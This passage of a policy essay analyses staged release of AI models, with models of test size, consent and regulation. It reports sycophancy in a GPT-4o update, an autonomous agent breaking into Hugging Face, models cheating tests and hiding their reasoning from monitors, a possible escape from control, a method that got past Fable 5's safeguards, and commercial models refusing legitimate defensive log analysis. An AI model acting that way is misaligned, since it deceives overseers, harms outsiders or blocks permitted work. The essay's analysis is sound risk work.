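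Common problems are hard to trace to the capability for a different reason, which is that many users would have had them anyway. Suppose 1% of people have a serious mental health crisis in a given month, and a chatbot raises this to 1.1%. In a test with 10,000 users and an equally large comparison group, about 110 users would be expected to have a crisis, compared with 100 people in the other group. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are 1,100 and 1,000, and researchers would detect the difference only slightly more often than not. Among a billion users, the same effect means a million extra crises a month. Finding effects like this requires a comparison group, and the developer should choose at random who gets access, because people who volunteer early may differ from those who don't.

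Researchers can learn more from a small test when they are looking for harmful answers rather than harmful effects on people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may behave safely in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The paper's method estimates how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so researchers can forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

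That is a large improvement on counting incidents, but it may not be enough. A test of 100,000 requests would support a forecast for 100 million, but a billion users making ten requests a day each would send 10 billion daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful requests with 25 rewrites of each and found that small changes in wording that kept the meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer. An estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour, although estimates for many requests can accurately predict the risk from new ones. Neither method can forecast a harm that comes from many individually harmless answers, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

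### Harms that need time or mass use

Some harms will not appear in a limited release however many answers the developer checks. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both wider use and the passage of time, and allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale. In that case, a short test on many people and a long test on a few may both miss the effect, even when researchers combine the results. If an AI tutor weakens skills that students need three years later, testing it on 36 million students for a month is no substitute for testing it on one million for three years. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow later evidence to change the meaning of earlier results, as it would if a developer realised that a model had recognised its tests.

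The model of Guerreiro and colleagues tends to underestimate slow harms. It assumes that the short-run harm equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so an early test is as likely to exaggerate the harm as to understate it. But a harm that starts near zero and builds up will nearly always look smaller in an early test than it turns out to be.

Gans's argument is strongest for harms that appear only with mass adoption. For example, AI-written job applications give a few users an advantage, but if everyone uses them, employers may stop trusting applications. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3, and half of harmful capabilities do damage only if most people use them. A 10% release is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.15 × 4.5 = 0.325 in the first period. If the planner releases to everyone after a clean result, the second period is worth 7 − 0.15 × 35 = 1.75, for a total of about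 2.1. Releasing to everyone immediately is worth 3.5, because it exposes both kinds of harm in the first period.

This advantage disappears if the damage lasts after the developer withdraws the capability, as a collapse of trust might. A developer could also release to everyone in one town or school system instead of to a tenth of people everywhere. That would reproduce mass adoption on a small scale if the effect is mostly local. It could work for schools, but probably not for elections or financial markets.

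### Consent

The calculations so far add up gains and losses but do not account for whether the test users agreed to take part. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) regards introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change.

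Van de Poel and Gans both believe that some effects of a technology cannot be predicted and emerge only in use. Van de Poel concludes that society should introduce new technologies gradually, whereas in Gans's model faster introduction is often better. They differ mainly because van de Poel gives more weight to avoiding large-scale harm and to keeping the technology easy to change.

Medical researchers ask each participant for informed consent. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same principle for engineering, but van de Poel finds that it does not transfer well. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, and asking all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. The information needed for informed consent may not exist yet, since the experiment is meant to discover it.

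He therefore derives sixteen conditions from the broader principles behind medical ethics. Seven are about avoiding harm. These include exhausting other reasonable ways to learn about the risks before the experiment begins. During the experiment, somebody must monitor the effects and be able and willing to stop it, and the scale should increase deliberately. Two conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility. Four protect people's autonomy: those involved should be informed, able to influence the experiment and free to leave it, and a democratically legitimate body should have approved it. The last three are about justice, and require protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for harm that cannot be reversed.

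The conditions on justice concern how benefit and harm are distributed among users, which the total of 6.65 does not show. Suppose again that ten users share any benefit and harm equally, the probability of harm is 0.3, and one of them is the test user. That user expects to lose 0.35 during the test and gain 0.7 afterwards, so a well-informed person might agree to take part. But if the capability proves harmful, the test user ends up at −3.5 and the other nine at 0, and the nine avoid the harm only because the test user suffered it. Full compensation would cost 3.5 in that event, or 1.05 on average, which the group could easily afford. However, money cannot make up for every harm, and a developer that can't compensate people for the worst plausible outcome has a weaker claim to run the test.

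The freedom to leave a trial also protects people less in some settings than in others. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where people often use technology in ways its designers did not expect. An employee whose company joins a trial may find it hard to refuse, so a signed consent form is poor evidence that they agreed.

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and experience may show that some need revising. For example, telling users exactly which harm researchers are looking for could change how the users behave and spoil the result. Approval by a legitimate body seems the hardest condition to override when a capability can harm bystanders, such as people defrauded by someone using a chatbot. They never joined the experiment and, unlike test users, cannot leave it by closing the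 chatbot.

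## Staged release in practice and whom it delays

The calculations so far let a small group try a capability while everyone else waited. When a capability could help attackers, developers usually choose the first users because they trust them, and the main purpose of the stage is to delay other people. But some of those people will not wait. They may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, or use a similar model from another developer. Daniel Commey works out who is left waiting in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

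### Four ways to release a dangerous model

In the model, a developer has finished an AI system useful for both attack and defence, and can choose among four policies. Under controlled access, people can use the system only through the developer's servers or with its permission. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the system at once and everyone can download it after a set time. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with very few restrictions.

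These policies affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they cannot get the system. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often lack the means to find a substitute.

Let λ be the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute while the developer restricts access. The chance that the group has found one after *t* years is

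1 − e^(−λ*t*),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes, for illustration, that λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance.

To cover later years as well, the model discounts future access at a rate ρ. A group's total access under restriction is then

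λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)],

which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives attackers more access than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster. With ρ at 0.35, the attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and the defenders 1.90, where permanent access from the first day would count as 2.86.

### Why release may still be worse

Restriction can favour attackers over defenders in this way and still be better than release. Suppose sophisticated attackers with permanent access would do 8 units of harm. Under restriction they would still do λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm, because they eventually find substitutes. When λ is 0.95, this share is 73%, so release adds the other 27%, or about 2.2 units.

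Release also helps defenders protect more systems and benefits ordinary users, but it gives opportunistic attackers a tool they would not otherwise have had, and nobody can recall published weights. If these other effects add up to a benefit of 2, release is slightly worse than restriction, even though the attackers are faster than the defenders. Release becomes better only when λ for attackers is above 1.05, which means an average wait of less than about 11 months. If the other effects add up to a harm, release is worse however fast the attackers are.

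The attackers' speed therefore determines only how much of their harm a planner should treat as unavoidable. Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller version of the model, first with one central set of assumptions and then with 2,048 others.

| Policy | Welfare under central assumptions | Share of the 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
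| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with few restrictions, immediately | −1.96 | 7% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases when the ranges are narrower and in 32% when they are wider. The model also assumes that wider access brings larger benefits to ordinary users. Controlled access is best in about 32% of cases when that assumption is weakest and in fewer than 7% when it is strongest. The table therefore does not support publishing weights in general.

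In the central case, it is better to release open weights with safeguards than without, even though skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. This result assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Experiments are needed to test whether real safeguards deter that much misuse.

Restrictions have already hampered at least one defender. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Commey recounts, the company's security team wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. But nobody compared the two kinds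 of model under the same conditions, so the incident does not show how often such refusals happen.

### The chance of a head start

A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the attackers' rate and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes around time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that the attackers still have nothing is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

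chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With λ = 0.95, μ = 2 and a window of half a year, μ/(μ + λ) is 0.68 and the second factor is 0.77, so the defender has about a 52% chance of finishing within the window and before the attackers. In 37% of cases the defender has not finished when the window closes, and in the other 11% the defender finishes within the window but after the attackers. Slow defenders are therefore the larger problem.

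| Average time defenders need | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 6 months | Unlimited | 68% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than keeping the window open forever. A developer that gives its partners engineers and money for repairs may therefore achieve more than one that only extends their exclusive access. These figures describe a single typical defender, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI model leaks from a partner. Organisations outside the programme benefit only if the partners' repairs reach them.

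### Open weights and GPT-2

Staging works differently for open weights, because each step is permanent. The best-known early example is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator. When the company announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then published larger versions, releasing the largest 264 days after the announcement. By then, two graduate students had already published their own copy, similar in size to the largest version.

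OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That was mildly reassuring, but how people used the smaller versions could not show what they would do with the largest one. Outside researchers waited up to nine months for the full model. The delay may also have given people time to prepare for machine-written text, but one company could do little to extend that time, as the students' copy shows.

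Later developers have mostly moved faster. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI released downloadable weights for Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model on its own servers first and published the weights 11 days later. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which most small organisations do not have. A well-funded attacker might therefore use published weights sooner than a hospital could.

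Substitutes for the best closed models are also arriving sooner. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from its previous estimate of six to ten months. The gap does not measure how long attackers wait, because they may steal a model sooner or need longer to learn how to use one. But a developer that plans a year-long head start should have a reason to think its model will be harder to match.

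### A limited test that approved a flattering model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reverse a stage of a release if it notices the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, expecting to make it more helpful. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

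After the full release on April 25, users quickly noticed that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

The limited test missed the flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect it. A larger test with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Wide use did reveal the problem, but it exposed ChatGPT's users to flattery for several days, and nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice. The case supports learning by deployment in one respect, since the company could undo the release quickly. But a test for flattery would have been a much less harmful way to look for the problem, and the expert testers' unease was a reason to run one.

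### Mythos and the defenders' window

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a clear recent example of a staged release that starts with defenders. In April 2026 the company kept the model from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme, expecting them to repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

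In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them, though a working exploit can help defenders decide which to fix first. The review therefore supports Anthropic's caution better than it supports the claim that Glasswing's partners gained a great deal.

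The seven months also give a rough idea of how long the head start might last. If attackers need seven months on average to find a substitute, λ is about 1.7. With μ at 2 and a half-year window, the chance of a head start is then 45%. If attackers need four months, the chance falls to 37%. These figures are averages over very different organisations. A large software company may repair its products in weeks, while a hospital that depends on old equipment may need years.

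Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a loss to Anthropic, whereas a planner weighing society's interests would also count what excluded users and defenders lost, and would count Anthropic's lost sales only to the extent that customers did not get the same benefits from its competitors.

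Judging what the stage achieved would require knowing how many systems the partners repaired before attackers could have exploited them, because the access dates show only that some organisations had the model before others. Commey recommends tying such an early-access window to results of this kind, including tested repairs and support for organisations that could not make repairs without it.

### The recall of Fable 5

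On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic therefore staged the release by ability as well as by user, giving the public most of what the model could do but not its most dangerous skills.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a general way around them, but the company expected that someone eventually would. Three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from both versions, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not check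 users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested older and weaker models, several of which could identify the same flaws and all of which could produce the same demonstration. If so, the method gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have.

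Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

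Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the danger was small. The company says government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. But on June 12, officials knew only that somebody had got past a safeguard on a very capable model, and they could reasonably worry about what else might get through.

With the benefit and harm assumed in the invented case, a short suspension made sense if the report raised officials' estimate of the probability of harm above the 22% threshold. If their estimate stayed well below that threshold, they should have let people use the model in the meantime. Officials also had to consider narrower measures, such as blocking only the reported method. This would have preserved far more of the model's benefit than withdrawing it, though Anthropic needed time to build the filter.

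The suspension affected defenders as well as possible attackers. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers using other models were unaffected. The episode shows that a company can recall a hosted model within hours, and that an order can be much broader in practice than as written. If Anthropic had been able to suspend particular groups of users or particular abilities, the same precaution would have disrupted defenders less.

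Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. That is probably right if no model can resist every such attack, but some weaknesses found after release might still justify a recall. The company has since proposed scoring each weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily people can use it and how easily they can discover it. The first criterion tests marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon method would have scored very low on it.

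### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 that same month gave about 20 government-approved partners time to look for security risks before the public had access. The company told customers to expect wider access within weeks and later released the model widely.

If none of the 20 partners runs into a certain fault, it could still affect about one in seven similar organisations, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/*n* rule for larger groups. The government had also vetted the partners. People whom officials trust are the least likely to misuse a model, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how criminals would use it. The partners can usefully attack the safeguards and report what they find, but this is expert testing and could be done without calling it a release, so such a stage is mainly useful for gaining time.

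OpenAI complained about the delay, saying in a statement carried by NDTV Profit that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. According to TechCentral, Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. His objection has some force, because officials may favour organisations they already know and can easily leave out a small company that maintains important software. But a developer may favour its best customers, so whoever chooses the partners should have to explain how the chosen group will protect everyone else.

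OpenAI's next model, Astra, more closely followed the pattern of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. OpenAI then decided to release Astra broadly but give its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the separation holds, most people can benefit from the model without waiting for its dangerous abilities to become safe. But the separation depends on filters, and the Fable case shows that filters let through some borderline requests they should block and interfere with some legitimate work.

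### When the developer keeps using the model

All of these stages delay people outside the company. The developer has the model from the start and may use it heavily whether or not anyone else can. The invented case assumed that a withheld model does no harm, but that is no longer a safe assumption for the leading AI companies.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming and other work but which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the models.

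The attack on Hugging Face shows that internal use of an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Commey cites OpenAI's finding that the attack came mainly from one of its own research models, which was available only inside the company and was being used in a security evaluation with reduced safeguards.

In the running example, the value of withholding depends heavily on how much harm internal use could cause. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3, and staff use brings a tenth of the benefit and risks a tenth of the harm. Withholding is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.35, much better than −3.5 for full release. But suppose internal use alone could cause the full harm of 45, perhaps because the model might escape the company's control, and release would add nothing to it. Withholding is now worth 1 − 0.3 × 45 = −12.5, much worse than full release, because people outside the company bear the same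 risk without getting the benefit. The best option is for nobody to use the model, which is worth 0, but a comparison of only release and withholding omits it.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been having a similar argument about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to go on training new ones at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* attributes this to an Axios report of November 24, 2026, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. One concern was that training rewards models for passing tests and can teach them to cheat. Another was that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought these problems were fixable.

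These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources, and outsiders have no access to the models. If the accounts are accurate, keeping the models internal is a poor answer to the second concern, because a model that deceives its monitors is also dangerous inside a company, especially if it writes the company's software or helps to train its successor. Business Today reports that the companies are considering limited access through business, scientific and mathematical products. This would give outsiders some of the benefit, but it would not reduce the risk from internal use.

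### A waiting period before building the next model

Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before putting a new frontier model to the most worrying kind of internal use, which is helping to create a more capable model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each model speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

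In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build and govern AI, and is not fixed. A delay has option value if people learn or repair something before it ends. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

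Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely dangerous AI will take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, since developers can keep using the previous model for research during each wait.

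The other problem is verification. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training schedule, so they cannot confirm the delay. The 14-day rule also exempts safety and security work, and the company decides what qualifies. Research that makes a model more reliable, for instance, may make it both safer and more capable. Since October, Anthropic has allowed METR to assess its models and safety practices independently, which could help if the assessors can see how staff use new models.

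### Patel's case for releasing to the public first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the waiting period but would start it only when the developer releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument. Releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get around its safeguards and do harm, but using it to build its successor is riskier. A developer should therefore release the model first, and if it considers even that too dangerous, it should not use the model to build the next one.

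Patel also thinks that the gap between internal and public models will grow if nobody intervenes, because each release may provoke the government or cost people their jobs, and a company can earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. He cites a leaked investor letter that put Anthropic's own use at about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. *Model access for third parties* estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and warns that safety researchers outside the companies could fall behind as a result. In that case, withholding a model delays people who might find its flaws.

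The argument works well for a model that may be pursuing its own aims, because such a model threatens whoever uses it. It works less well for misuse. A company might reasonably trust its own monitored staff with a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, and still refuse to release it to hundreds of millions of strangers. Patel's rule would therefore forbid some internal uses, such as AI research, only because releasing the model to the public would be dangerous.

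Patel also seems to believe that a period of public use without problems would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. AdamYedidia doubts this, with good reason. Members of the public rarely ask a model to design and train another one, so they would not see how it behaves when it does. A model that can deceive its monitors might also behave well in public but badly when it can influence its successor. Public use is a much better test for failures that appear in everyday tasks.

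It can also be hard to decide what counts as a public release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so releasing Fable could count as releasing both. The public would then have tested a version that blocks many requests, while the developer's researchers used one that does not. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* raises this problem for a related proposal, noting that companies might give outsiders weakened versions of their models or charge so much that few people could use them.

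The rule could also push developers into releasing too early, because they could not use a model to build the next one until the public had it. If a limited release would reveal nearly as much as a full one, it makes more sense to start the waiting period with the limited release and use the test-size formula to decide how many people to include. Outside safety researchers could use the less restricted version under supervision at the same time, since they are the most likely to try kinds of work that ordinary users do not.

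## Taxes, liability, quotas and approval as rules for release

Amodei's waiting period and Patel's alternative are both rules that would apply to every developer, whatever it thinks of its own model. A government writing such a rule can't tailor it to each release and seldom knows what developers really believe about the risks. It can make developers pay for harm after it happens (liability), charge them in advance for the harm it expects (a tax), limit the number of users (a quota), or require approval before release.

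Many economists prefer charges to limits because a charge leaves the decision to the developer, who usually knows the product best. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the two in their model of beta testing and favor limits for AI, mainly because they expect developers to be more optimistic than society.

### Paying for harm after it happens

In the model, the developer collects the whole benefit of use through the price, but other people bear most of the external harm. A tax or court award equal to that harm would fill the gap. Let *b* be the benefit from one more user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let *h* be the harm that this use does to others. Leaving out the small share of *h* that the developer suffers itself, the developer's expected profit is

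*b* − *E*_d(*h*),

where *E*_d is an expectation based on the developer's beliefs. Society's expected gain is *b* − *E*_s(*h*), based on society's beliefs. If the beliefs are the same, so are the two expressions, and the developer will test, release and withdraw exactly when a planner would. This is the paper's third proposition. The regulator doesn't have to forecast anything, only measure the harm afterwards.

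The result fails when developers are more optimistic, because then

*E*_d(*h*) < *E*_s(*h*).

The developer thinks harm is less likely than society does, so it expects to pay less and releases some capabilities that a planner would hold back. Suppose all the harm in the invented case falls on other people, and the developer must pay 45 if it occurs. Society puts the probability of harm at 30% and expects a period of full release to lose 3.5, but a developer that puts it at 10% expects to make 10 − 4.5 = 5.5.

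A regulator who knew this could triple the charge to 135, which would bring the developer's expected bill up to 13.5. But the same charge would stop a developer who shared society's beliefs from releasing a product with a 20% probability of harm, which is worth releasing. No charge at all would deter a developer who was certain that its product was safe. (This takes society's beliefs as the standard, and the planner may of course be the one who is wrong.)

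### When the developer cannot pay

Charging a developer for harm also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, even if everyone agrees about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability by assuming that a developer never pays more than its revenue in the same period. In the invented case, the developer would pay 10 for the harm instead of 45. At a 30% probability of harm, it expects to make 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, while society expects to lose 3.5. The developer would release at any probability of harm below 100%.

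A developer with other assets has more to lose. At 30%, it would hold back if it stood to lose about 24 on top of its revenue. Liability should therefore restrain a large, diversified company better than a start-up, although in a catastrophe even the largest company's assets would cover only a small part of the damage.

Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance. But Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

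### Charging for expected harm in advance

A regulator could set its own charge in advance. At a 30% probability of harm, it would charge 13.5 for a period of full release, and the developer would expect to lose 3.5 however optimistic it was. Limited liability matters less here because, if the charge exceeds the revenue, the expected harm exceeds the benefit and the regulator wants the product withheld anyway.

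However, the tax does not correct the size of a test. In the earlier example with 100 million people, each test user caused a net loss of 10, the information was worth 1 to each person in the population, and the best test had 2.5 million users. A developer that is optimistic about the test expects to gain more from the information. If it values the information at 1.4 per person, it will test on 4.9 million people, even though the tax makes it bear the full loss from each user.

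A further charge can correct this. Let π(*m*) be the chance that a test on *m* people reveals anything, *N* the population, and *G*_d and *G*_s the gains per person that the developer and society expect from the information. The extra charge is

π(*m*) × *N* × (*G*_d − *G*_s),

which comes to 0.5 × 100 million × 0.4 = 20 million for a test of the right size. Guerreiro and colleagues prove in their fourth proposition that a tax with such corrections leads the developer to make the planner's choices. But the regulator needs to know *G*_d. It can't simply ask, because pessimists pay less and every developer would claim to be one.

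The fifth proposition describes the best tax when developers' beliefs are private and the regulator must charge everyone the same amount per user. After the test, a uniform tax works perfectly, because the regulator can charge nothing if the product is beneficial and take the whole price if it isn't. During the test, the same rate applies to developers who want tests of different sizes. Suppose two equally common kinds of developer value the information at 2 and 4 per person. Under the best single rate, they test on 900,000 and 3.6 million people, which yields net values of 21 million and 24 million. The right size would yield 25 million in either case.

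So in this example the tax still achieves 90% of what is possible, and it does badly only when developers disagree much more than they do here. The shortfall doesn't come from using money as such. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could match the best outcome if it confiscated the revenue of any developer whose test was the wrong size, though such a tax would effectively be a quota.

### A limited release, then approval

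The sixth proposition sets out the favoured rule. If the expected harm is no greater than the benefit, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the first release at the planner's preferred number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many people, so they all test on exactly that number, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. The regulator can also set the cap to account for harms that users overlook, which a charge for harm to others would miss.

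This works because the most pessimistic developer in the model has the same beliefs as society, so developers can differ from society only by being more optimistic. A cap could not make a more cautious company, such as one afraid of bad publicity, run a larger test than it wanted. The regulator does not have to find out what developers believe, but it does need good estimates of the harm and of how much a test would reveal.

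If nobody can reverse the release, as with published model weights, the rule shrinks to a single decision to approve or refuse.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

In that model, everyone sees the test results, but a real developer often sees more than its regulator. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) studies a regulator who knows that the firm learns at least as much as the regulator does, but not what the firm learns or how. The firm expands a technology step by step and irreversibly, and it is more willing to take risks than society is. The regulator can use any mixture of taxes, subsidies and limits, and can change them as its own information changes. It looks for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

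The answer is an adaptive sandbox, in which the firm can expand up to a limit without paying extra tax but may not go beyond it. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it made the decisions using only its own information, so it rises with reassuring evidence and falls with bad news.

The invented case shows why there is no tax inside the sandbox. Suppose the firm bears 27 of the total harm of 45. It wants to release if the probability of harm is below 10/27, or about 37%, while society's threshold is about 22%. If the firm chooses to stop, its estimate must be above 37%, so the regulator would agree if it had the same information. If the firm wants to go on, its estimate could be 5% or 35%. The regulator can't tell which, so it needs the limit in case the estimate is 35%.

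A subsidy would make matters worse by keeping the firm going after its estimate had passed 37%. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that other rules with the same worst-case guarantee never do better than the sandbox and sometimes do worse, provided they don't alternate between rewarding and penalising expansion. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the sandbox halfway, because it is best to let a firm stop early if it chooses to, and if a firm reaches the limit, the regulator still can't tell whether the firm's confidence is justified.

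### When nothing goes wrong

The limit matters most when the harm would come as a rare disaster. Every month without one makes the firm more confident, but perhaps not confident enough for society. Suppose that the firm and the regulator both start with a 40% probability of harm, and a trial exposes one harmful capability in five. Before the trial, the firm expects full release to bring it 10 − 0.4 × 27 = −0.8, so it holds back. After a clean trial, the probability of harm is

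0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 35%.

After a clean trial, the firm expects to gain 0.6 and wants to release, although the expected loss to society is about 5.7. Without the trial, the firm would have released nothing. Since 92% of trials come out clean, the trial leaves society worse off by 5.2 on average, before counting any harm during the trial. A clean result would justify release only if the trial exposed at least 57% of harmful capabilities.

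Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst way for a firm to learn. Under it, the lack of bad news makes the firm just confident enough to take each further step. A tax that suited the firm's initial beliefs does not prevent this, because the firm grows more confident while the tax rate stays the same. If the possible harm grows faster than the benefit as the technology expands, the worst-case loss is unlimited unless the regulator caps how far the technology can expand.

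A small difference in the firm's risk aversion can determine whether the worst-case loss has a limit. In one of their examples, the regulator's risk aversion (γ in earlier sections) is 2. If the firm's is 1.6, the worst-case loss levels off as the technology expands, but if it is 1.4, the loss grows without limit.

This is a serious objection to relying on Altman's "ship product and learn", since what the company learns may reassure it too easily. But a rule designed for the worst case can be too strict in ordinary cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results concern the form of the rule, not how strict it should be. They also count AI among the technologies that regulators may learn little about unless they invest in finding out. If regulators learn nothing, the limit never moves, and the adaptive sandbox becomes an ordinary quota.

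### When developers know more

The strongest argument for liability is that developers may know things that regulators don't. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for harm that actually occurs works well if developers have much better information than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce the charge.

The table shows society's expected welfare over two periods under each rule, when society puts the probability of harm at 30%. This assumes that use by at least 10% of people reveals within one period whether the capability is harmful, that the developer can then withdraw it, and that a developer with nothing to gain does not release it.

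| Rule | Developer also says 30% | Developer says 10% | Developer knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 6.65 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Pays for harm up to its revenue | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 10% release, then approval | 6.65 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| One decision, no trial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

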